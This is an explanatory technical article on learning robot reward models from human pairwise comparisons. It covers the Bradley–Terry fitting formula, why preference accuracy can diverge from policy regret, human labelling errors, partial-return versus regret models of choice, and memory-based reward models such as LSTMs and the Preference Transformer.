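# Reward Model Accuracy and the Alignment of Robots and Agents Trained on Human Comparisons

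## How is a reward learned from pairwise comparisons?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a numerical reward scores each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total future reward. In an arcade game, the on-screen score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula that turns camera images and joint angles into a measure of how well a robot has laid a table. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human judgement instead. A person watches two short recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to score behaviour, and the robot then trains to earn high scores.

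*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that two research groups independently introduced the idea of learning from comparisons in 2011. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" is a newer name that also covers other kinds of feedback, and most people know it from the training of language models. The learned reward is usually the robot's only information about its goal, so a mistake in the reward model is also a mistake in what the robot trains for.

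### The terms, through one task

In one task from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues at Stanford, 2026), a robot arm has to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. The paper describes two attempts that show why a reward for this task is hard to write. In one, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. A program that only checks whether the toast has reached the plate would pass the unhygienic attempt.

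The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the arm, the spatula and the toast are. The Stanford robot's two camera views capture only part of it. An *action* is one command to the arm's joints. A *policy* is the rule that chooses the next action, in practice another neural network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt from start to finish, and a *segment* is a short stretch of it, such as the second or so in which the spatula slides under the toast.

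A reward function $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state $s$ and action $a$. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return, $J(\pi)$.

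The *true reward* is the function that would express what the person wants. Nobody can write it down for the toast. Simulated benchmarks come with a reward function of their own, and researchers treat that one as the true reward when they check results. The *regret* of a policy is the amount by which its average true return falls short of the best achievable:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi)$$

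where $\pi^{*}$ is the best possible policy. If $\pi^{*}$ averages a true return of 10 and the trained policy averages 7, the regret is 3.

### The training loop

Most robot studies still follow the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier systems had also fit a reward to comparisons, but those closest to this work relied on hand-coded features and handled bodies with about four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Christiano and colleagues used deep networks for both the reward and the policy, and trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom as well as agents for seven Atari games.

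The loop begins with an untrained policy, which moves more or less at random. The software records its movements and cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recording.

After reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task, a contractor watches two clips and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the dataset excludes incomparable pairs. To choose which pairs to show contractors, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

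The next step fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, using a formula explained in the following part. The reward model then takes the place of the missing reward function, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on its scores. These scores shift whenever the reward model changes, so stored scores become outdated. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, reports that PEBBLE, a 2021 method, rescores all its stored experience after each change. The retrained policy behaves differently, which supplies new clips for people to compare, and the process repeats.

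On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed close to those trained by the same kind of algorithm on the task's own reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Atari games were harder. Agents learned a good deal on most of them with 5,500 comparisons, but on Qbert the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level.

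The loop has changed little since. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it to train a simulated robot arm, but a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, makes the comparisons instead of a person.

Training of this kind is *online*: new behaviour and new comparisons keep arriving while the policy learns. *Offline* training starts from a fixed store of recordings. People compare segments from the store, the fitted reward model scores every recorded step, and an algorithm trains a policy on the scored recordings without any new trials. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training is more practical because online training needs people to take part throughout and may expose users or hardware to unsafe behaviour while the policy is still exploring. The method of Torne and colleagues can be used offline,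 with one round of training on the initial recordings, or online, with repeated rounds of trials, comparisons and updates. However, Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they gathered comparisons only at the start while the policy kept running new trials. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies never ended. The policy had moved on to behaviour that the early comparisons did not cover, a problem known as distribution shift.

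### From choices to scores

The reward model, written $\hat r$, gives a number to each step. Adding these numbers over a segment $\sigma$ gives the segment's score, $S(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first segment:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{S(\sigma_1)} + e^{S(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma_1) - S(\sigma_2))}}$$

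Suppose the clip in which the spatula slides cleanly under the toast scores 2 and a clumsier one scores 1. Since $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, the predicted chance that a person picks the clean slide is 7.39 divided by their sum of 10.11, or 73%. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to turn the gap between two players' ratings into the odds of a win.

Fitting means adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities suit the answers people gave. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

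$$L = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all comparisons. The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (½, ½) for a tie. In the toast case, picking the clean slide adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. Picking the clumsy one adds $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ and leads to a larger correction to the scores. *PrefO2O* (2026) and other papers still use the formula and the loss in this form.

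The gap between two clips' scores depends on how often people choose one over the other. If 100 people compare the same two clips and 73 choose the first, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. If all 100 choose the first, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the designers have to limit the scores some other way. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for people sometimes pressing the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance of a purely random reply, though real people are inconsistent in less regular ways. Under this assumption, the same score gap predicts that 71% of people will choose the first clip instead of 73%, and every prediction stays below 95%.

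### What the comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey centred on language models, that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the fit unchanged. This is harmless for a language model that receives one score per answer, because the best answer stays the best. But a robot collects a reward at every step, and its attempts can differ in length, so the added amount can change which attempt has the highest total.

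*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. The best policy takes the shortest path. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes each step worth +1. The return of every five-step segment then rises by 10, so the difference between any two such segments stays the same, and so does the predicted preference. But whole attempts differ in length, so their ranking can change. Under the original reward, reaching the goal in 10 steps returns −10 and wandering for 100 steps returns −100. After the change, the returns are +10 and +100, and the best policy is to avoid the goal. Both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

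The toast robot faces the same hazard if an attempt ends as soon as the toast is on the plate. If the constant is too high, the robot can get more reward by delaying. A constant that is too low rewards ending the attempt quickly by any means, and dropping a slice may be the quickest way if that also ends the attempt. In grid worlds where episodes end at the goal, Knox and colleagues found that reward learning from summed scores performed extremely poorly without a correction, with both human and artificial preferences.

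If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every return and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks. When a simulated robot fell, they applied a penalty instead of ending the episode. They said they did this because an early ending gives the agent a hint about the task, though Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant helps explain why fixed lengths are so common in the field. Christiano and colleagues also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, since the comparisons did not determine the constant. Zero is an arbitrary choice, which is harmless when attempts have equal length but can change the ranking of policies when they don't.

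*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons between segments of every length would determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The segments must vary in length because a constant added to every step's reward cancels out when two segments are equally long. People must also make mistakes at the rate the formula predicts, because that rate shows how far apart two segments are in total reward. A split of 73 to 27 indicates a gap of about 1, and a split of 95 to 5 a gap of about 3, whereas the choices of a judge who never erred would show only which segment was better.

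A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best action when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A judge who makes no mistakes ranks the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average with a prize of 9 and +0.5 with a prize of 11, so the best action depends on a difference that the comparisons don't capture. Robot datasets are also far from meeting the conditions of the proof, since they contain only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, usually between segments of a single length.

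A single comparison also cannot show which step in a segment led to the preference, because the label applies to the segment's total reward. Training has to infer this from many overlapping comparisons, and it does not always succeed. In a table-setting task, Torne and colleagues plotted the output of a reward model they had trained on overall preferences and found a large spike near the end of the recording, at a moment when the robot had completed no major part of the task.

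### Preference accuracy and regret

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons that were not used to fit it. *Preference accuracy* is the share of these held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the segment the person chose. A model that does this in 850 of 1,000 comparisons has a preference accuracy of 85%.

Measuring accuracy requires only labels, but measuring regret requires a full training run and a true reward to check the result against. That is one reason so much of the evidence comes from simulation. In simulation, a program can also answer the comparisons by choosing the segment with the higher total under the task's own reward. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences uses such scripted labels instead of people because of the cost. On a physical robot there is no true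 reward to look up, so researchers count successes instead. Torne and colleagues, for example, ran 20 trials per method.

A reward model can have high accuracy and still produce a policy with very high regret, as a small example with made-up numbers shows. The example has 100 behaviours, numbered by true value from 1 (worst) to 100 (best), which form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Training a policy here means picking the behaviour with the highest learned score.

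Model A orders the behaviours correctly, except that it puts behaviour 1 at the top. It gets the 99 pairs that include behaviour 1 wrong and the other 4,851 right, for an accuracy of 98%. The policy picks behaviour 1, so its regret is 99, the largest possible.

Model B ranks the top 50 behaviours correctly and places them all above the rest, but reverses the order of the bottom 50. It gets 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs wrong, an accuracy of about 75%. The policy picks behaviour 100, so its regret is zero.

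Accuracy weights every pair equally, but the policy depends only on which behaviour scores highest. Model A's single error would also be easy to overlook, because a test set of 500 random pairs would include behaviour 1 only about ten times. The harm from this error depends on how thoroughly the policy searches. A weak search that draws ten behaviours at random and keeps the highest-scoring one ends up with behaviour 1 one time in ten, and otherwise with the best of its ten. A search through all 100 ends up with behaviour 1 every time.

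The example is extreme, and a model that got every pair right would select the best behaviour. But the example does show a mismatch that is present throughout the method. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the reward is fitted to predict comparisons but then used to train an agent, and that this may lead to worse policies. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy". Experiments are needed to show how often the mismatch matters in practice, and few have been done with robots. Wan and colleagues, whose literature search closed in early July 2026, found controlled measurements of the mismatch for language models but none for learned judges of robot behaviour.

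## How well do comparisons record what people want?

Researchers compute preference accuracy against people's answers, so a reward model that reproduces a mistaken answer gets credit for it. People make mistakes, disagree with one another, compare clips that are almost equally good, and judge from video that leaves things out. They may also be answering a different question from the one the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

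### Slips, disagreement and near-ties

Mistakes are common even among people who know the rules. Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and taught them a delivery game in which driving the van into a sheep costs $50 and ends the run. They discarded the answers of 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules. Of the other 85, 35 (41%) at least once preferred a clip with a sheep collision to a clip without one. Each person judged 40 to 50 pairs, so the share of wrong answers may have been far lower than 41%.

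Occasional mistakes do limited damage because different people make them on different pairs. If three people judge the same pair and each is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Screening also helps. Crowd workers for Uni-RLHF, a collection of human-labelled benchmark tasks, reached 98% agreement with experts on one driving task after the organisers added examples and filtered the answers.

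Disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose half the raters of the toast robot care most about hygiene and the other half about not dropping food. They would split evenly between the attempt that used the gripper fingers and the attempt that dropped the toast. The Bradley–Terry formula treats an even split as a sign that two clips are equally good, so the fitted model would give both attempts the same score even though every rater had a firm opinion. PrefMoE, a more recent reward model, allows for mixed groups of raters.

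Other splits are close because the clips are similar. A score gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people pick the better clip, and distinguishing this from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 answers on that one pair. Fitting the reward model reduces this problem by pooling evidence across many pairs, and a wrong answer about two nearly equal clips does little harm.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how much people disagree while a policy is learning. They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run, and had 50 people judge every pair of clips. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for no more agreement than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.1 in the first of ten rounds, when the figure moved more or less at random, and had risen to 0.45 by the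 last.

Training a reward model only on pairs where people agree can lead to a worse policy than training it on random pairs. Metcalf and colleagues used the first round of answers to train one reward model on the 100 pairs with the most agreement and another on 100 random pairs. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 1 matches a policy trained on the task's own reward. For walking, the policy scored 0.56 with the high-agreement pairs and 0.87 with the random pairs. Random pairs also did better for standing, and there was little difference for running. The 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks. Random pairs may do better than high-agreement pairs because they include near-ties, which the model can learn from to score similar clips alike.

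Adding raters doesn't help when they all miss the same thing. If the spatula tears the underside of the toast and neither camera captures it, 50 people may unanimously prefer the clip with the torn slice. Their answers would fit what the video shows but be wrong about the toast, and their high agreement would make the error look like reliable data. A clip also doesn't show what happens after it ends, and raters may or may not take that into account.

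### Two accounts of how people choose

Under the *partial-return* model, people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the larger sum. The standard fitting formula is based on this model and scores each clip by its summed reward, $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$.

Knox and colleagues proposed a different account, the *regret* model, in which people judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. Let $V^{*}(s)$ be the highest average return that any policy can collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ the highest it can collect if it first takes action $a$. The difference between them is the cost of that action. A segment's regret is the sum of these costs:

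$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

People then tend to choose the segment with less regret:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}$$

This is the regret of a few steps, not of a whole policy. When chance plays no part, a segment's regret simplifies to the best return available at its start, minus both the rewards collected during it and the best return still available at its end.

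For example, if an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step and starts five steps from its goal, the best available return is −5. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal. It collects −2 and has −3 still to come, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In clip B it takes two steps away. It also collects −2, but now has −7 to come, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return model predicts an even split between the clips, since the agent collects −2 in both. The regret model predicts that 98% of people choose clip A.

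The partial return and regret models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall that ends just before the crash, and one of a car that avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no penalty. The second has less regret if scraping the wall was the best move available.

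The models also make different predictions when luck is involved. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100. Buying one loses 0.9 on average, so a clip of someone buying a ticket has a regret of 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. The regret model predicts that 71% of people will prefer a clip of someone walking past the shop to a clip of someone buying a ticket, even if the ticket wins. Partial return strongly favours the winner's clip, which scores +99 against 0 for walking past. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a third model, based on the change in expected return, which also favours the winner. It counts both the rewards collected during the clip and the prospects at its end, including any luck along the way.

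### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the first two accounts on players of their delivery game. The van moves on a 10 × 10 grid and earns $50 for reaching its destination. Each step costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. Since the researchers had taught everyone these values, they could calculate the partial return and regret of each three-step clip. After exclusions, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

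The researchers compared the two accounts by cross-entropy loss, the measure of misfit used in training. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return reached 0.62 and regret 0.57, so both did better than guessing but left a lot unexplained. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 54% for people's actual answers under partial return and 57% under regret. The pairs were unusually hard for at least one account to predict, because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the two disagreed.

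A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the start of a clip, its rewards and its end, reduced the loss to 0.55. In this fit, people gave the prospects at the end of a clip nearly as much weight as the rewards within it, but the prospects at the start only about half as much. So they looked beyond the clip, though not exactly as the regret model predicts. Adding a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved none of the fits.

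This game involved no chance, and without chance, judging segments by regret always leads to the same choices as judging them by change in expected return. The experiment therefore shows that people care about prospects, but it cannot show whether they would prefer the lottery winner.

The way people choose can also change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed one group of players each clip's partial return and another group its regret, without telling anyone to use the number. Each group's answers moved towards the account whose number it saw. This isn't possible in real projects, where the true reward is unknown, so the researchers also tried training people to apply one account. The training changed people's answers too. Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones. When people learned the method in one game and then judged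 clips from another, only the partial-return training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training had tired people out.

### Judging what the robot can do

The regret model assumes that people imagine the best possible behaviour after a clip ends, but a trained robot may not be able to behave that well. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a person who prefers it may be training a car that will sometimes drive off the edge.

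To test whether such beliefs affect people's answers, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared the same kinds of clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crashes favored caution more (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and a third group that saw no introductory video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

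Dandekar and colleagues then used a small grid world with a cliff to test how mistaken beliefs about an agent affect its policy. When the agent acted at random half the time, labels based on the belief that it was flawless led to an average return of −8.45, while labels based on its true rate of random actions led to −7.36. But accurate beliefs did not always help. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, the average return was 3.11 with labels based on the belief that it was flawless and only 1.47 with labels based on the true rate. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a robot's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of comparisons.

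### Fitting the reward under the wrong account

Most reward models are fitted on the assumption that people choose by partial return. If people choose by regret instead, fitting estimates the *optimal advantage*, $A^{*}(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s)$, because that is the number per step that best explains their choices. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when an algorithm treats this number as a reward.

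If the estimate is exact, the mistake does not harm the final policy. The best action scores 0 in every state and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises its total score always takes the best action. Training can also be faster, because the agent learns straight away whether a step was good instead of waiting to see where it leads.

Real reward estimates contain errors, which can add up when an agent returns to the same place. Suppose a delivery van can circle a block in four steps and the reward model wrongly scores each step +0.05. Every lap adds 0.2 to the return, so without discounting, the highest-scoring policy circles forever and never makes the delivery. If every possible loop instead has a negative total, the highest-scoring policy always ends the attempt, even in a task where it should keep going.

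The 2023 study tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using artificial choices that followed the regret model. Each run compared a policy that treated the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action at every step. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted which policy would do better. This may explain why the partial-return formula often works even though it describes people less accurately.

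Fitting a reward under partial return can fail badly, though. Knox and colleagues collected human answers in two stages, and fitted rewards to the first 1,437. On a scale where 0 is a policy that moves at random and 1 is the best possible, the reward fitted under partial return led to a score of −12.7. The reward fitted to the same answers under regret led to 0.999.

The cause was the undetermined constant in the reward. In the first stage, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the game ended, so fitting the partial-return formula could not determine whether an extra move was good or bad. The second stage added pairs in which one clip ended earlier. With all 1,812 answers, both formulas gave near-optimal policies, but removing the early endings lowered the score back to −12.7. On smaller samples of the full set, the regret formula gave near-optimal policies more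 often.

Switching to the regret formula has drawbacks too. In simulations, fitting by regret when the choices followed partial return did more harm than fitting by partial return when they followed regret. Fitting by regret also requires the value of the best possible behaviour under each reward tried during fitting, which means repeatedly solving the control problem that the reward was supposed to help solve. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that worked for a grid game with six reward features, but left extending it to complex tasks for future work.

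### Labels from people and from a program

Scripted labels, which a program calculates from the task's own reward, follow the partial-return model without error. Metcalf and colleagues tested how well such labels substitute for human ones on their three tasks. In the first round, people judged the same 200 pairs of clips for standing, walking and running. The researchers dropped the 27 pairs that most people felt unable to judge and labeled the rest by majority choice.

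The table shows how often the majority agreed with the program in that round and how the resulting policies performed. A return of 1 again means that a policy did as well as one trained directly on the task's reward.

| Task | First-round agreement | Return after first round (people / program) | Return after last round (people / program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
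| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, people's labels led to better policies than the program's labels on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the ties and weak preferences in the human answers. The program never labeled a pair as tied, even when both clips showed near-random movement.

Running had the lowest label agreement and the smallest gap between the two policies, so Metcalf and colleagues concluded that policies can be similar without strong label agreement. The early running results support this only weakly. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, and after so little training even the policy with access to the true reward may have learned very little, in which case all the policies would look alike. The results over all ten rounds are better support, because average returns from the two kinds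 of labels stayed within 0.02 of each other on every task even though the labels often differed.

The policies diverged after the last round, when training continued for another 310,000 steps without new comparisons. The program's labels now led to better policies on all three tasks. The margin was widest on standing, which also had the lowest label agreement over all of training. So label agreement may matter more once the reward model stops changing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide a policy when it already behaves almost as intended. But people agreed with one another most in these late rounds, which suggests that the comparisons had become easier.

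The scoring also favours the program, because the same reward produces its labels and measures success. A policy trained on human answers could lose points for doing what people preferred. How far a written reward differs from what people want depends on the task. In one drone study, a hand-written reward agreed with human choices only 60.7% of the time. Experiments with scripted labels are useful for comparing algorithms, but they leave out this source of error.

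### What one answer leaves out

A single overall choice between two attempts doesn't record how the rater judged each quality. If a rater picks the better attempt on each of speed, hygiene, smoothness, placement and damage, the five verdicts can form 32 patterns, but an overall choice has only two possible values. When a rater prefers a robot that touched the toast with its fingers to one that dropped it, nobody can tell from the choice whether the rater cared little about hygiene, thought dropping the toast was worse, or didn't notice the fingers.

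Freeform Preference Learning, the method Torne and colleagues developed for the toast robot and other tasks, records a separate judgment for each quality. A person watches two complete attempts, names the qualities that seem relevant in ordinary words, and picks a winner for each. In the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair, under 41 different labels. Collecting each answer was about 50% faster than collecting a single overall choice, because the person gives several answers after watching the videos once.

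One reward model learns from all of these answers. Given the name of a quality and a recording of an attempt, it scores the attempt on that quality alone. Fitting uses the standard formula, applied to one quality at a time.

Because the model builds on a pretrained vision-language model, it can use the similarity between labels such as "fast" and "speed". The researchers then choose a list of representative qualities and train the policy to reproduce the actions recorded in each attempt, given that attempt's score on each quality. When the robot is in use, they set these scores high, and the policy produces the behaviour it learned for high scores.

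Torne and colleagues tested the method on four physical tasks: putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. On average it beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points. Robots trained only on success or failure learned to put the tableware in the right places, but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down.

The separate scores also let a robot combine qualities it had never seen together. In one simulated task, the recordings showed a nut being placed quickly on a left-hand peg and slowly on a right-hand peg. The freeform policy learned to place it quickly on the right. Its throughput was 1.19, against 0.73 for a policy trained on the same number of overall preference comparisons. The freeform policy could also switch to the left-hand peg on request, without retraining.

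Richer answers do not explain all of this. In a simulated task of sorting objects into containers, the freeform policy succeeded 84% of the time and the policy trained on a matching number of overall preferences succeeded 79% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Another policy used the freeform reward model but averaged its scores into one number and learned by a different algorithm. It succeeded only 18% of the time, so how a policy uses the scores may matter as much as the answers behind them. The method's designers also have to choose a fixed list of qualities for the policy and how high a score to request on each.

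## Does reading the whole sequence make a reward model more accurate?

The usual form of the Bradley–Terry formula adds up *Markovian* rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. But people watch a segment as a video, so an early event can change how they judge a later one. A *non-Markovian* reward model allows for this by making each step's score depend on earlier steps too.

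### What a sum of step rewards leaves out

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and then open a door, and its state contains only its position. In one clip, it grabs the key and then pushes the door. In another, it pushes the locked door first and grabs the key afterwards. Apart from the walk in between, the clips contain the same two steps in a different order, so both get the score

$$r(\text{at key}, \text{grab}) + r(\text{at door}, \text{push})$$

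The totals are equal whatever values training gives to these two rewards, so the formula predicts that people will split evenly between the clips, but almost everyone would prefer the first.

The problem disappears if the state also records whether the robot has the key, because pushing the door with the key is then a different step from pushing it without the key. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this solution. It describes a task as an automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving from one to the next, and adds the current stage to the robot's state. A program then compares attempts, mainly by how many subgoals the robot completed in the right order, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. The method needs no human judges, but someone has to define the stages in advance.

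For some tasks, nobody can specify in advance what a reward model should remember, so the model has to learn this from people's scores. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gymnastics display, which judges can score even though the start and end of each manoeuvre are hard to define formally.

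A sum may also fail because of how people remember. According to the peak-end rule, people's ratings of a past experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and on how it ended. Suppose a rater judges clips of the toast robot only by their worst moment. This rater strongly prefers a clip with no dropped toast to a clip with one drop, but is indifferent between one drop and two. A sum of step rewards has to subtract the same amount for each drop. If it subtracts 5, the formula predicts that 99% of such raters prefer one drop to two, when the true figure is 50%. Subtracting less reduces this error but understates how much the raters mind the first drop.

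It is not obvious that a robot should learn to judge by the peak-end rule. A reward model that reproduces this rule would predict people's ratings better, but a robot trained on it might aim for one impressive moment and a good finish, and neglect the rest. Early and colleagues raise this problem but do not resolve it. If people would on reflection want uniformly good behaviour, the model with the higher preference accuracy could produce the worse policy.

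### A network with a memory

The simplest reward model is a *feed-forward* network, which takes one state and one action and produces one number. It passes no information from one step to the next, so it cannot solve the key-and-door problem, no matter how large it is.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, from step to step. Each new state and action updates the hidden state, and the reward can depend on the result:

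$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t) \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

Training has to find both the update rule $\delta$ and the reward $\hat r$. In the key task, $h$ could come to record whether the robot has the key.

Early and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of the task. An agent moves around a square for up to 100 steps, and its state is only its two coordinates. It earns a reward of 1 for each step inside a treasure zone, but only if it has already visited a key zone. A program labelled each recorded attempt with its total return, and the networks learned to predict these totals. On held-out attempts, the feed-forward network had a mean squared error of 7.76, and three LSTM designs had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 2.8 steps' worth of treasure for the feed-forward network and 0.6 to 0.7 for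 the LSTMs.

This is direct evidence that memory improves prediction when a task requires it. But the researchers built this task to require memory, and a total return contains much more information than a person's choice between two clips.

The LSTM design that predicted total returns best, on both the key task and a moon-landing task, was not the best one for training agents. The three designs differed in how they produced step rewards. This one predicted the return collected so far and took the change from one step to the next as the reward, but its step rewards were poor. In the moon-landing task, a craft has to stay on a pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover. Agents trained on this design's rewards almost never hovered, while agents trained on another design, which calculated each reward from the hidden state and the current step, learned to do so reliably.

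In these experiments the agent received the hidden state as an extra input. Without it, an agent at the treasure has no information about whether it has visited the key zone, and the same action in the same place earns a reward only some of the time. Agents trained on the true reward but without the hidden state performed poorly.

### How the Preference Transformer scores a segment

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a reward model from the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their model changes the standard formula in two ways. The reward for a step depends on all the steps up to that point, and each reward has a weight that depends on the whole segment:

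$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t \qquad \hat r_t = \hat r(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the segment.

A transformer combines information across steps through *attention*. An attention layer calculates each output as a weighted sum of values from several steps, and training determines how the layer sets those weights. In the Preference Transformer, the first attention layer is *causal*, so its output for step $t$ depends only on steps 1 to $t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ is calculated from this output, so it doesn't depend on later steps either.

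The second attention layer is *bidirectional* and has access to all steps at once. It turns the output for each step into the reward $\hat r_t$ and two vectors, $q_t$ and $k_t$. The product of $q_i$ and $k_t$ measures how relevant step $t$ is to step $i$. The layer rescales these products so that the weights from each step sum to 1, and averages them over all steps:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_t\rangle}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle}}$$

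The final weights are positive and sum to 1, so a segment's score is a weighted average of its step rewards. One striking moment can dominate the score. When Kim and colleagues plotted the weights for a four-legged robot in a maze, the spikes coincided with events such as the robot turning towards the goal or flipping over.

### What reaches the policy

Policy training uses the step rewards $\hat r_t$ without the weights. The policy therefore maximises a different quantity from the one the model uses to predict people's choices.

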